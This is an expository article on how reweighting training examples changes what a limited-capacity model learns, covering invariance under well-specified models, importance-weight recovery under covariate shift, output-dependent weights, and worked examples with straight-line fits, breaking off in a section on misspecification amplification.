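# When reweighting training data changes what a limited-capacity model learns

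## Background: training as the minimising of a weighted average error

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means choosing the parameters so that the function's outputs come close to a set of known answers. Almost all training does this by reducing an average error, which depends on how much each item counts. Developers often give some items more weight than others, either deliberately or without noticing.

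A training example is an input paired with an output. For a model that predicts taxi fares, the input could be the distance of a ride and the output its fare. The loss is a number that measures the model's error on one example. If a 5 km ride cost 14 euros and the model predicts 12, the commonly used squared loss is (14 − 12)², or 4.

The risk is the expected loss over a stated distribution of examples, such as all the rides in one city in one year. Nobody has the receipt for every ride, so training uses the average loss over the examples at hand, called the empirical risk. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the standard justification that, if the examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest, the empirical risk of any fixed model equals its risk on average.

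A model's risk depends on the distribution over which it is measured. A fare model, for example, has one risk over airport trips and another over short downtown trips. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the prediction losses that OpenAI published for 13 language models, all measured on one fixed set of held-out data from the company's own codebase. Those losses measure how well the models predict OpenAI's code. On court records or poems, the same models would have other losses and might rank differently.

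The model class is the set of input-output functions that the model can represent as its parameters vary. For example, a model that predicts a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre has two parameters, and its class is the set of all straight lines. The minimizer is the member of the class with the lowest risk.

### The weighted objective

Now give each example $i$ a weight $w_i$, a number that is zero or more. Training looks for the function $f$ in the class $F$ that makes the weighted sum of losses smallest:

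$$\min_{f \in F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ the recorded output and $\ell$ the loss. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and setting a weight to 0 is equivalent to deleting the example. As long as the objective has no other terms, such as a penalty on large parameters, multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant does not change the minimizer, so only their ratios matter.

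The oldest reason to weight examples unequally is that the sample differs from the population of interest. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) considers two groups that make up 40 and 60 percent of a population but 90 and 10 percent of the sample. The correction weights each example by its group's population share divided by its sample share. In a survey of 100 people, the 90 from the first group each get a weight of about 0.44, and the 10 from the second group each get a weight of 6. The groups' total weights are then 40 and 60, matching their population shares. Such a weight is called an importance weight, the ratio of an example's probability under the intended distribution to its probability under the sampling distribution.

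Rare classes raise a related problem. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a detector that passes every payment is right 99.9 percent of the time but catches no fraud. Giving fraudulent payments more weight increases that detector's weighted average error. Even if the sample matches the population, the developer can choose weights to reflect which errors matter more. Weights can likewise account for a missed tumour being worse than a false alarm.

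Weights also arise when only some items in a dataset are labelled. Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, so an algorithm may choose at random which items to send to a human, with higher odds for the informative ones. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, describe the usual method, which weights each selected item by one over its probability of being selected. An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection gets a weight of ten, so it counts for itself and for the nine similar items that, on average, went unlabelled.

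Mixing data sources can weight examples even if no $w$ appears in the program. Suppose computer code makes up 10 percent of the text a developer has collected, but 30 percent of the text the language model trains on. Relative to the collection, code then has an importance weight of 3 and everything else a weight of about 0.78. Kimura and Hino list other uses of weighting, including reducing the weight of examples whose labels are probably wrong and raising the weight of a disadvantaged group to improve fairness.

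The data-mixing case relies on the equivalence between repeating an example and weighting it. Showing an example $k$ times adds its loss to the sum $k$ times, which is the same as giving it a weight of $k$, so the two objectives and their minimizers are identical. Fractional weights also work if the developer draws examples at random with probability proportional to weight, although the objectives then match only on average.

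The equivalence applies only to the objective. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the parameters in small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the step size. Karampatziakis and Langford point out that one step multiplied by $k$ is generally different from $k$ separate steps, because the slope of the loss changes along the way. In the simplest version of their squared-loss example, with a learning rate of 0.5, each ordinary step halves the gap between prediction and answer, so four steps reduce it to a sixteenth. A single step with the gradient multiplied by four overshoots the answer and leaves the prediction as far away as it started, on the other side.

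### Capacity, and whether the truth is in the class

Capacity is the range of functions a model class can represent. A shirt maker who cuts only three sizes has less capacity than a tailor who cuts to measure, and some customers will get a poor fit whichever three sizes the maker chooses. For the purposes of weighting, capacity is limited when no model in the class can match the target everywhere.

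A problem is realizable, or well-specified, when the model class contains the true relation between inputs and outputs. If the city's tariff is a fixed charge plus a constant rate per kilometre, a straight line describes it exactly, so the fare problem is realizable for the class of straight lines.

A problem is realizable when the class contains the best function of the inputs, even if that function still makes errors. Two rides of the same length can cost different amounts because one of them sat in traffic, so no function of distance alone can predict both fares exactly. Under squared loss, the best function predicts the average fare at each distance, and the remaining risk cannot be reduced using distance alone.

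Suppose instead that the rate per kilometre drops after the tenth kilometre. The true relation now has a bend that no straight line can match, so the problem is misspecified, meaning that some avoidable error remains however much data there is. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) uses the textbook example, in which the true relation is quadratic and the model class consists of linear functions.

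Gogolashvili and colleagues stress that even very flexible model classes can be misspecified, so "misspecified" does not simply mean "too few parameters". A class of smooth functions, however large, does not contain a function with a jump in it, such as the jump in price when a night surcharge starts at exactly ten o'clock. Extra capacity usually lets a class approximate the true function more closely, which is good enough for many purposes, but the parameter count alone does not determine whether a problem is realizable.

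### Three reasons a trained model is wrong

A misspecified class is only one way to end up with a bad model. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error into three parts, and the split is useful because each part has a different remedy. Write $R(f)$ for the risk of a function $f$, and consider four functions:

- $f^*$, the best function of any kind
- $f_F$, the best function in the class, which is the minimizer
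- $f_n$, the function in the class with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples
- $\tilde f_n$, the function that the training algorithm actually returns

Then

$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so this is bookkeeping and needs no assumptions about the data. (Bottou and Bousquet average each term over the random draw of the training set.)

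The approximation error arises because no model in the class can match the bend in the tariff. Removing it requires a different model class, not more receipts or a faster computer.

Estimation error comes from having too little data. With twenty receipts, three of them from a night of terrible traffic, the line that best fits the receipts differs from the line that best fits all trips in the city. More receipts reduce this error. A larger class tends to increase it, because the model has more ways to fit accidents of the sample. This is the classic reason for keeping capacity low.

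Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops somewhere other than the best fit to the training data. An and colleagues built a small example involving weights, using a model with a single parameter. Its risk has two dips, a shallower one at −1 that suits the first group and a deeper one at +1 that suits the second. With the population and sample shares given above, examples from the second group carry a weight of 6. They trained the model at a learning rate of 0.5 with stochastic gradient descent, which bases each step on randomly chosen examples. The weighted run started at 1.1, close to the deeper dip, but ended up at −1 within a few steps. A run that resampled the data to match the population shares started further away, at 2.0, but moved close to +1 and stayed there.

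Overshoot is again the cause. Near +1, each second-group example moves the weighted run to the other side of the dip and doubles its distance from the bottom, whereas each one halves the resampled run's distance. Both runs had the same objective and the same minimizer, but comparing only the final models would wrongly suggest that weighting and resampling minimize different objectives.

The three errors trade off against each other. Bottou and Bousquet observe that when computing time rather than data is the scarce resource, it can be better to optimise less accurately and process more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent is among the worst methods for minimising the training loss but among the best for reaching a low risk.

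Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) organise their review of modern networks, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, around the same three-part division, but call the second part "statistical error". They show that the theory is uneven, with many analyses bounding the first two errors but assuming that training found the exact minimum. The guarantees they present for all three errors at once apply to networks with a special parallel structure, trained by a particular variant of gradient descent. For the networks that companies deploy, researchers usually rely on experiment and judgement to attribute a given mistake to one of the three causes.

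### Imitation as a case of the same problem

The output in a training example can be something a person did, rather than a fact like a fare. Imitation learning trains a model, the imitator, to copy the behaviour of a person or policy, the demonstrator. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model is trained in the same way as for taxi fares, with the recorded situations that the demonstrator met as inputs and the action taken in each as the output. For a self-driving car, the input might be a camera image and the output the driver's steering angle.

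Language models are first trained this way. The input is the text so far and the output is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The usual loss, called logarithmic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, and finds that standard next-token training is behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss. When the text is human writing, the demonstrators are the people who wrote it.

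A single language model is trained to imitate text written by a great many people. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that misspecification can arise when a model of limited capacity is trained on the distribution of all internet text.

Developers today combine imitation with other training methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. How much each stage contributes to the result is debatable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Some proposals for making AI safe rely on imitation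 much more than current practice does, on the reasoning that a close enough copy of a trustworthy person would be about as safe as the person.

In all these settings someone chooses the weights, whether by writing them into the loss, repeating some documents, or recording more of a driver's motorway trips than emergency stops. This choice changes the objective but doesn't always change the minimizer. Extra weight on airport runs doesn't change the best line if the tariff is straight. If the tariff is bent, the model "must make errors somewhere", as Byrd and Lipton (2019) write of a line fitted to a higher-order polynomial in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, and where it makes them depends on the weights. When can one change the weights without changing what the model learns?

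## Two claims about weights, and what each assumes

The invariance claim is that changing the weights doesn't change the minimizer if some model in the class is already the best possible at every input. The recovery claim applies only to correct importance weights, which make training on the sampling distribution equivalent to training on the intended distribution, even if no model in the class fits well. People often confuse the two claims because both imply that training yields the intended minimizer, but they rest on different assumptions and fail in different circumstances.

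### A survey with two questions

Suppose a pollster asks the public yes-or-no questions. Ninety percent of people say yes to question A, and 20 percent say yes to question B. A model trained on the answers with log loss outputs the probability of a yes.

A model with one number per question learns 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. Putting nine times as much weight on A multiplies A's part of the total loss by nine, but that part is still lowest when A's number is 0.9. B's number affects only B's part of the loss, so it stays at 0.2.

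A model with a single number $m$ has to use it for both questions. If A has a share $s$ of the total weight, then a share $a = 0.9s + 0.2(1-s)$ of the weighted answers are yeses, and the average loss is $-a\log m - (1-a)\log(1-m)$. The minimum is at $m = a$, so the weights now matter:

| Weight on A : weight on B | Model with one number per question | Model with a single number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 |
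| 3 : 1 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.725 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.83 |

The middle column illustrates the invariance claim. For the recovery claim, suppose the pollster's records contain nine answers to A for every answer to B, but future users will ask the two questions equally often. The importance weights are 0.5/0.9 (about 0.56) for each answer to A and 0.5/0.1 (5) for each answer to B. These weights make the two questions count equally, so the single-number model learns 0.55 instead of 0.83. That is the best single number for the intended mix, but it is still badly wrong about both questions.

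### The invariance claim

Write $r(x, f)$ for the expected loss of a function $f$ at the input $x$, averaged over the outputs that can occur there. Suppose the class $F$ contains a function $f^*$ with $r(x, f^*) \le r(x, f)$ for every input $x$ and every $f$ in $F$. Then for any weights $w(x) \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w(X)\, r(X, f^*)\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\,w(X)\, r(X, f)\,] \quad \text{for every } f \in F.$$

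The proof is to multiply the inequality at each input by $w(x)$, which cannot reverse it, and then average over the inputs.

This shows that $f^*$ is a minimizer, but not that it is the only one. If every weight is positive, another function can tie with it only by having the same expected loss at essentially every input, which under squared or logarithmic loss means making the same predictions. If some weights are zero, functions that make different predictions can tie. For example, if question B has zero weight, the two-number model can predict any number for B without changing the weighted loss. Similarly, a straight line fitted only to taxi rides of exactly 5 km can have any slope, as long as it passes through the right fare at 5 km.

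Under logarithmic loss, the true conditional distribution of outputs always qualifies as $f^*$ if the class contains it. Feng and Tian (2024) show this in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning. At any input, a model's expected loss exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative.

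Statisticians have also used the converse of this claim as a definition. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a fitted quantity, such as the slope of a line, well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. To test this, they fit the model under several input weightings and check whether the quantity changes, an approach they trace to Halbert White's work in 1980. They applied the test to counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts, concentrating the weight on different ranges of one input at a time. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative when they weighted tracts with low percentages most heavily and positive when they did the same for tracts with high percentages. No single slope described the relation, so the slope an analyst reported would depend on which tracts were in the sample.

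Buja and colleagues regard exact well-specification as an ideal that real data never meet. If they are right, the invariance claim is at best approximately true in practice, and how closely it holds depends on the class.

### The recovery claim

Let $q$ be the sampling distribution of inputs and $p$ the intended one. Assume covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of outputs to inputs, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in their demographics, although the same symptoms point to the same diseases everywhere. Then for any function $f$,

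$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right] = \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_p[\,\ell(f(X),Y)\,].$$

The $q(x)$ cancels, which completes the proof. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) The weighted risk equals the intended risk for every function, so the two have the same minimizer in any model class.

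The standard source for both claims is *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). The identity was already familiar from importance sampling, and survey statisticians had an estimator based on it. Shimodaira then worked out which weights are best. The ratio $p/q$ is best when the model is misspecified and the sample is very large, while a correctly specified model does best with unweighted data. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these extremes, and Shimodaira proposed choosing them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

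Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) still use this in-between option in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. They raise the importance weights to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, and study linear prediction with squared loss. If the linear model is correct, the best coefficients are the same at every $\lambda$, consistent with the invariance claim. If the linear model is wrong, any $\lambda$ below 1 may move them away from the intended minimizer. In the pollster's case, the single-number model's value is 0.83 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.725 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0.55 at $\lambda = 1$. The reason to accept a partial correction is that a few very large weights can make the estimate erratic.

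### Weights that depend on the output

The proof of the invariance claim needs weights that are functions of the input alone. To see what happens otherwise, let the weight $w(x,y)$ depend on the output too. Under logarithmic loss, a model that can represent anything then learns

$$\tilde P(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(x,y')\,P(y'\mid x)}.$$

A weight that depends only on $x$ cancels from the top and bottom, leaving the true distribution, but one that depends on $y$ does not cancel, so it changes the target. Suppose the pollster gives every yes three times the weight of a no. The two-number model now learns 0.96 for A and 0.43 for B. It can still represent 0.9 and 0.2, but they no longer minimise its loss.

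The fraud detector described earlier is a case of this, because its weights depend on whether a payment was fraudulent. If each fraud counts 999 times as much as each honest payment, the best prediction for a payment with a true fraud probability of one in a thousand is 0.5. That may suit a developer who wants more alarms, but anyone who reads the output as a probability will greatly overestimate the risk.

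Language-model developers do the same thing when they collect several answers to each prompt, discard the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as fine-tuning weighted by reward. Each answer's weight is its reward if positive and zero otherwise, so the target is the original distribution of answers multiplied by these weights and rescaled. Extra capacity brings the model closer to this filtered distribution, which is usually what developers want, and does not restore the original one. Choosing which *prompts* to include is different because it weights only the inputs, and a model with enough capacity would give the same answers to each prompt regardless.

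The effect compounds when each model trains on selected outputs of the previous one. If the threefold preference for yes applied in every round, the two-number model's answer to B would go from 0.2 to 0.43, then 0.69, then 0.87. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a richer version in which users pick the outputs they like and their tastes shift with what they see. When all the training data come from these picks, the system moves toward a state where one output dominates, and which output that is depends on the initial advantage. Mixing in enough reference data from outside the loop leads to a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point.

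Output weights are correct under target shift, in which the proportions of the outputs change but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. For example, more of a doctor's coughing patients have flu in winter than in summer, so the probability of flu given a cough changes, but flu produces the same symptoms all year. The recovery identity still holds if the weight is the ratio of the joint probabilities of input and output, which here depends only on the output.

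Leaving out the correction has very different effects under covariate shift and target shift. According to *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2022), the bias from wrong weights under covariate shift vanishes as the model class grows, because the function to approximate is the same whatever the weights. Under target shift, wrong weights change that function, so a larger class fits the wrong function more closely. A small simulation compared the two cases using polynomials of degree two and three. Under covariate shift, where the true relation was cubic, the unweighted degree-three model predicted about as well as the weighted one. Under target shift, leaving out the weights clearly increased the error at both degrees.

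For yes-or-no outputs, the distortion is easy to correct. Gogolashvili notes that only the ratio of the two classes' weights matters, and that the distortion follows a known formula, which one can invert. A clinic that knows the proportion of patients with flu in each season can use a flu model trained on winter patients in summer without retraining it.

"Depends on the input" must mean the input the model receives. Suppose the pollster's records contain the answers but not which question each person heard. Extra weight on question A then depends on something the model does not see, and it raises the proportion of yeses. The best prediction is 0.55 at equal weights and 0.83 at nine to one, however many parameters the model has. These match the single-number model's results because in both cases one prediction has to cover both questions. Survey weights based on income also change the best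 prediction if income influences the answers and the model does not see it.

### Inputs that the sample never contains

The recovery identity divides by $q(x)$, so the sampling distribution must cover the intended one, meaning that any input that can occur in use must have some chance of appearing in the sample. If the pollster never asked question B, its importance weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. There would be no answers to weight, so the weighted average would omit B's half of the risk. Feng and Tian call an infinite ratio "not fixable in general". Many analyses assume more than coverage. For example, Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, require the ratio to stay below a fixed constant at every input.

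A correct model class sometimes makes coverage unnecessary, because the observed inputs can be enough to determine all the parameters. If the taxi tariff really is a straight line, receipts for rides of 2 km and 5 km determine the fare for a 30 km ride, even though nobody in the sample took one. The two-number survey model is also correct, but data on A provide no information about B. Even when the observed inputs determine all the parameters, the sample cannot reveal a mistake about the class. If the rate drops after the tenth kilometre, receipts for short rides will fit the straight line perfectly, and the prediction at 30 km will be wrong.

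### What the loss rewards

The function that is best at every input depends on the loss. It is the true conditional distribution for logarithmic loss, the conditional average for squared loss, and the conditional median for absolute error. The same problem can therefore be realizable for one loss and misspecified for another. For example, average taxi fares might rise linearly with distance while median fares do not, because traffic jams raise only the higher fares.

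The loss also matters in the survey example. Under absolute error, the best number for A is 1, because most people in A say yes, and the best number for B is 0. A two-number model learns 1 and 0 under any positive input weights. These numbers are still invariant to the weights, but they are no longer the true proportions of yeses.

Some losses for fine-tuning language models change the target deliberately. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes many of them as a choice of how much probability to give the recorded next token and how to spread the rest over the alternatives. In the survey, if the target gives 90 percent to the recorded answer and splits the other 10 percent evenly between yes and no, the optimum is 0.86 for A and 0.23 for B, instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Reweighting the questions still has no effect on a model that can represent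 both numbers.

Penalties on the parameters cause a more serious problem, since they can make a correctly specified model sensitive to the weights. Buja and colleagues show this for ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared coefficients. Suppose fares are exactly 2 euros per kilometre with no fixed charge, the model has only a slope $b$, and training minimises the average squared loss plus $9b^2$. The solution is $b = 2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]/(\mathbb{E}[x^2]+9)$. With all the weight on 3 km rides the learned rate is 1 euro per kilometre, and with all the weight on 9 km rides it is 1.80. The same error in the rate produces a larger loss on longer rides, so the fixed penalty has less effect on the solution. Statisticians usually let the penalty shrink as the data grow, and the dependence on the weights shrinks with it.

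### Does weighting help when the class is right?

If every positive weighting has the same minimizer, a developer can choose weights for another reason, such as getting the most out of limited data. Shimodaira's result favours equal weights, but it compares only ways of weighting the likelihood, and only as the sample becomes infinitely large. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed both restrictions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*.

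Their learner has $n$ labelled examples from the sampling distribution and no labels from the intended one. The model has $d$ parameters, the class contains the true conditional distribution, and only the inputs shift. Unweighted maximum likelihood, which is ordinary training with logarithmic loss, returns a model $\hat f$. Once $n$ passes a threshold, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$R_p(\hat f) - R_p(f^*) \;\le\; c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_p I_q^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

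where $R_p$ is the risk under the intended distribution and $c$ is a constant. The matrices $I_p$ and $I_q$ are the Fisher information under the intended and sampling distributions, which measures how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from the truth. $I_q^{-1}$ represents how imprecisely the sample determines the parameters, and $I_p$ represents how much that imprecision costs on the intended inputs. Without any shift the two matrices cancel and the trace is just $d$, the number of parameters.

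Suppose a linear regression has ten inputs that follow independent standard normal distributions in the sample, and the intended distribution has the same spread but a centre 3 units away. The trace in the formula rises from 10 to 19, so the same guarantee takes almost twice as many examples, even though the class is correct. Importance weighting cannot recover the lost accuracy. Ge and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, which means that in the worst case over the possible true parameters, no method can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor (apart from the logarithm). In their analysis, the guarantee for the weighted estimator is never better than the one for the unweighted estimator when the class is correct. Their result for weighted training also requires a bounded density ratio, which the unweighted result does not.

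For misspecified models, however, they find that weighting can help. In some cases, unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the wrong model no matter how much data it has, while the weighted version converges to the intended minimizer. They also give an error bound for weighted training that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But their proof that weighting is the best possible method covers only specially constructed distributions and classes, so the case for weighting a misspecified model is less complete than the case for not weighting a correct one.

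It is unclear which result applies to a large neural network. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to make their problems "approximately" well-specified. That is plausible for many tasks, but their theorem assumes exact specification and, in its main form, a training loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack.

Approximate specification also gives a weaker kind of invariance. Suppose some model in the class comes within 0.01 of the lowest possible expected loss at every input. Then under any weighting, the minimizer's excess over that lowest loss has a weighted average of at most 0.01, because otherwise the first model would have a lower weighted average loss. This bounds only the average, so inputs that carry 1 percent of the total weight could account for all of the excess and have an average excess of 1. Under logarithmic loss, a model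 with an excess of 1 on a question with only one correct answer gives that answer a probability of 37 percent.

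## How the weights choose the solution when the model cannot fit the truth

When no member of the class is best at every input, training returns the one with the smallest weighted average error. Every possible function can be pictured as a point in space, and the model class as a flat floor. The problem is misspecified when the true function lies above the floor. Training then returns the point on the floor nearest the truth, called the projection of the truth onto the class, with distance defined by the weights.

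For squared loss this is easy to show. Let $f^*(x)$ be the average output at the input $x$. For any function $f$ and any weights that depend only on the input,

$$\mathbb{E}[w(X)(Y-f(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}[w(X)(f^*(X)-f(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[w(X)(Y-f^*(X))^2].$$

The cross term vanishes because $Y - f^*(X)$ averages to zero at each input. The last term does not contain $f$, so training can only reduce the first term, which is a squared distance between $f$ and the truth $f^*$. Putting more weight on some inputs makes errors there count more toward this distance. If the model can represent $f^*$, then $f^*$ minimizes the distance under any weights, because its distance from itself is always zero. This is the invariance claim. If the model cannot represent $f^*$, changing the weights can change which of the model's functions is closest to it.

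Logarithmic loss works the same way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of squared distance. In Halbert White's classical account from the early 1980s, which built on results from the 1960s, maximum likelihood with a wrong model still converges to the member of the model class with the smallest divergence from the truth. Gogolashvili and colleagues add that this divergence is an average over the training inputs. The model that minimises it can be very different from the one that minimises the average over the inputs seen in use.

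Picturing the model class as a flat floor is accurate for straight lines and other classes in which the average of two members is also a member, but it is a simplification for neural networks. The functions a neural network can represent form a curved surface, and two points on that surface can be equally close to the truth but far from each other. A small change in the data weights can then switch the minimizer from one to the other.

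### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$, with no noise, and the class consists of straight lines. (A car's braking distance grows with its speed in roughly this way.) Let $x$ range over an interval with midpoint $m$ and half-width $h$, and write $x = m + u$. Then

$$x^2 = m^2 + 2mu + u^2.$$

Only the $u^2$ term is nonlinear. If the weight is uniform over the interval, the best line replaces $u^2$ with its average, $h^2/3$, so it has slope $2m$ and mean squared error $4h^4/45$.

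With $x$ uniform on $[0,2]$, the best line is $2x - 2/3$. It is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and its mean squared error is 0.089 on each half of the interval. With all the weight on $[1,2]$, the best line is $3x - 13/6$. The table also gives two weightings in between.

| Weight on [0,1] : weight on [1,2] | Best line | Error on [0,1] | Error on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 2x − 0.67 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
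| 1 : 3 | 2.15x − 0.86 | 0.130 | 0.067 |
| 1 : 9 | 2.38x − 1.21 | 0.285 | 0.039 |
| 0 : 1 | 3x − 2.17 | 1.34 | 0.006 |

Every straight line has an average error of at least 0.089 over the whole interval, so no weighting can produce a line with an error below 0.089 on both halves. As more weight moves to the upper half, each reduction in error there also comes with a larger increase on the lower half. Moving from equal weights to 1 : 3 lowers the error on the upper half by 0.022 and raises it on the lower half by 0.041. Moving from 1 : 9 to 0 : 1 lowers the error on the upper half by another 0.033 and raises it on the lower half by more than 1.

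With a quadratic term added, the model no longer has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. The functions $a + bx + cx^2$ include the true function, $x^2$, so fitting with any weighting that covers at least three different inputs recovers it exactly. Even with all the weight on $[1,2]$, the fit is perfect on $[0,1]$.

Extra capacity offers no such protection if the model still cannot fit the truth. If the truth were $x^3$, the best quadratic for $[1,2]$ would have an error of only 0.0004 there but about 2.0 on $[0,1]$.

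Statisticians know this problem from comparing studies. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) points out that two studies can use the same input variables, output and model and still estimate different parameters. In its example, a study of inputs between 0 and 1 finds a slope of 1, and a study of inputs between 1 and 2 finds a slope of 3. The results seem contradictory, but both describe the same noiseless curve. The difference in input ranges is easy to spot when there is only one input, but studies with many inputs can also differ in how the inputs occur together, which the usual summaries of each input on its own won't reveal.

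They also observe that a wrong model tends to look right over a narrow range. Because the error grows with the fourth power of $h$, halving the range divides the error by 16. On $[1,2]$ the best line is typically off by about 0.07, while the outputs run from 1 to 4. An analyst with slightly noisy data from that range would have little reason to doubt the straight line.

Random sampling has a similar effect to reweighting, because each sample happens to contain more of some inputs than others. Two random samples of five points from the curve give different best-fitting lines even without noise, whereas five points from a straight line always give that line. Statisticians still commonly treat the inputs as fixed, which *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls perilous when the model is misspecified.

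The usual formula for the uncertainty of a slope relies on this practice. Buja and colleagues compared it with methods that remain valid in large samples when the linear model is wrong, using their data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient on industrial land use was 2.8 standard errors from zero by the usual formula, which most analysts would call clear evidence of an effect, but only about 1.5 by the robust methods. Curvature could explain the difference, but so could noise whose size varies between tracts, which also invalidates the usual formula.

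### Flexible models that are still wrong

This problem also affects flexible models. Suppose a treatment works only if a patient takes two drugs together, so the benefit is 1 for patients who take both and 0 for everyone else. An additive model sums a separate effect for each drug. It can use any curve for the effect of each drug's dose, so it has no fixed number of parameters, but it cannot represent an effect that depends on the combination.

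With equal weight on the four possible combinations, the best additive model predicts a benefit of 0.75 for both drugs, 0.25 for either one alone, and −0.25 for neither. If the patients who take neither drug get zero weight, the model fits the other three groups perfectly and predicts −1 for the fourth. Making the two dose curves more flexible would not help.

Gogolashvili and colleagues studied this question for a family of methods called kernel ridge regression. The prediction for a new input is a sum with one term per training example, and each term uses a function called the kernel to measure how similar the new input is to that example's input. Training minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on complicated functions. The kernel determines the class of functions the model can learn. One kernel gives straight lines, others give polynomials or very flexible smooth functions,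 and the "neural tangent" kernel approximates certain neural networks.

Their main theorem allows any weights, right or wrong. Multiplying the sampling distribution by the weights gives a new distribution of inputs. Let $f'_F$ be the projection of the truth under that distribution and $f_F$ the projection under the intended one. The trained model $\hat f$ then satisfies

$$\|\hat f - f_F\|_p \;\le\; (\text{a term that shrinks as } n \text{ grows}) + \|f'_F - f_F\|_p,$$

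where $\|\cdot\|_p$ is the root-mean-square distance under the intended distribution $p$. The second term does not depend on $n$, so more data cannot remove it. It is zero if the weights are the correct importance weights or if the class contains the truth. The theorem requires that both projections exist, that the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow, and that the weights are not too extreme.

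The requirement that the projections exist excludes every case in which the truth lies outside a universal class. A universal class, such as the one given by the widely used Gaussian kernel, can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes. It has no member nearest to a truth outside it, because for every approximation there is a closer and more complicated one. In the geometric picture, the truth is infinitely close to the floor without being on it, so with unlimited data the weights make no difference to the result. Wrong weights therefore have a lasting effect only in classes that are not universal, such as polynomials of fixed degree, additive models, and neural tangent kernels for networks of finite width.

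With limited data, even a universal class can be sensitive to the weights. In a small simulation, Gogolashvili and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, with training inputs centred on 0 and test inputs centred on 1.5. Training without weights did slightly better than training with importance weights when the true function was gently curved, but the importance weights helped when it was almost a step function, which this kernel approximates poorly. They then fitted the gently curved function with polynomials of degree one to seven. Weighting clearly helped at degree one, where the model is a straight line.

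A large neural network probably falls between these cases. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that extra parameters bring a problem closer to being well-specified, which would explain why researchers often find large models robust to shifts in their inputs.

### Misspecification amplification

Even if the class contains a function that is close to the truth everywhere, training may not find it or anything about as good. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even with unlimited data.

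The setting is squared loss under covariate shift. Some function $\bar f$ in the model class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input, so its mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ under any distribution of inputs. The developer knows nothing about the test distribution except that no input is more than $C$ times as likely under it as in training, which makes $C$ an upper limit on the importance weights.

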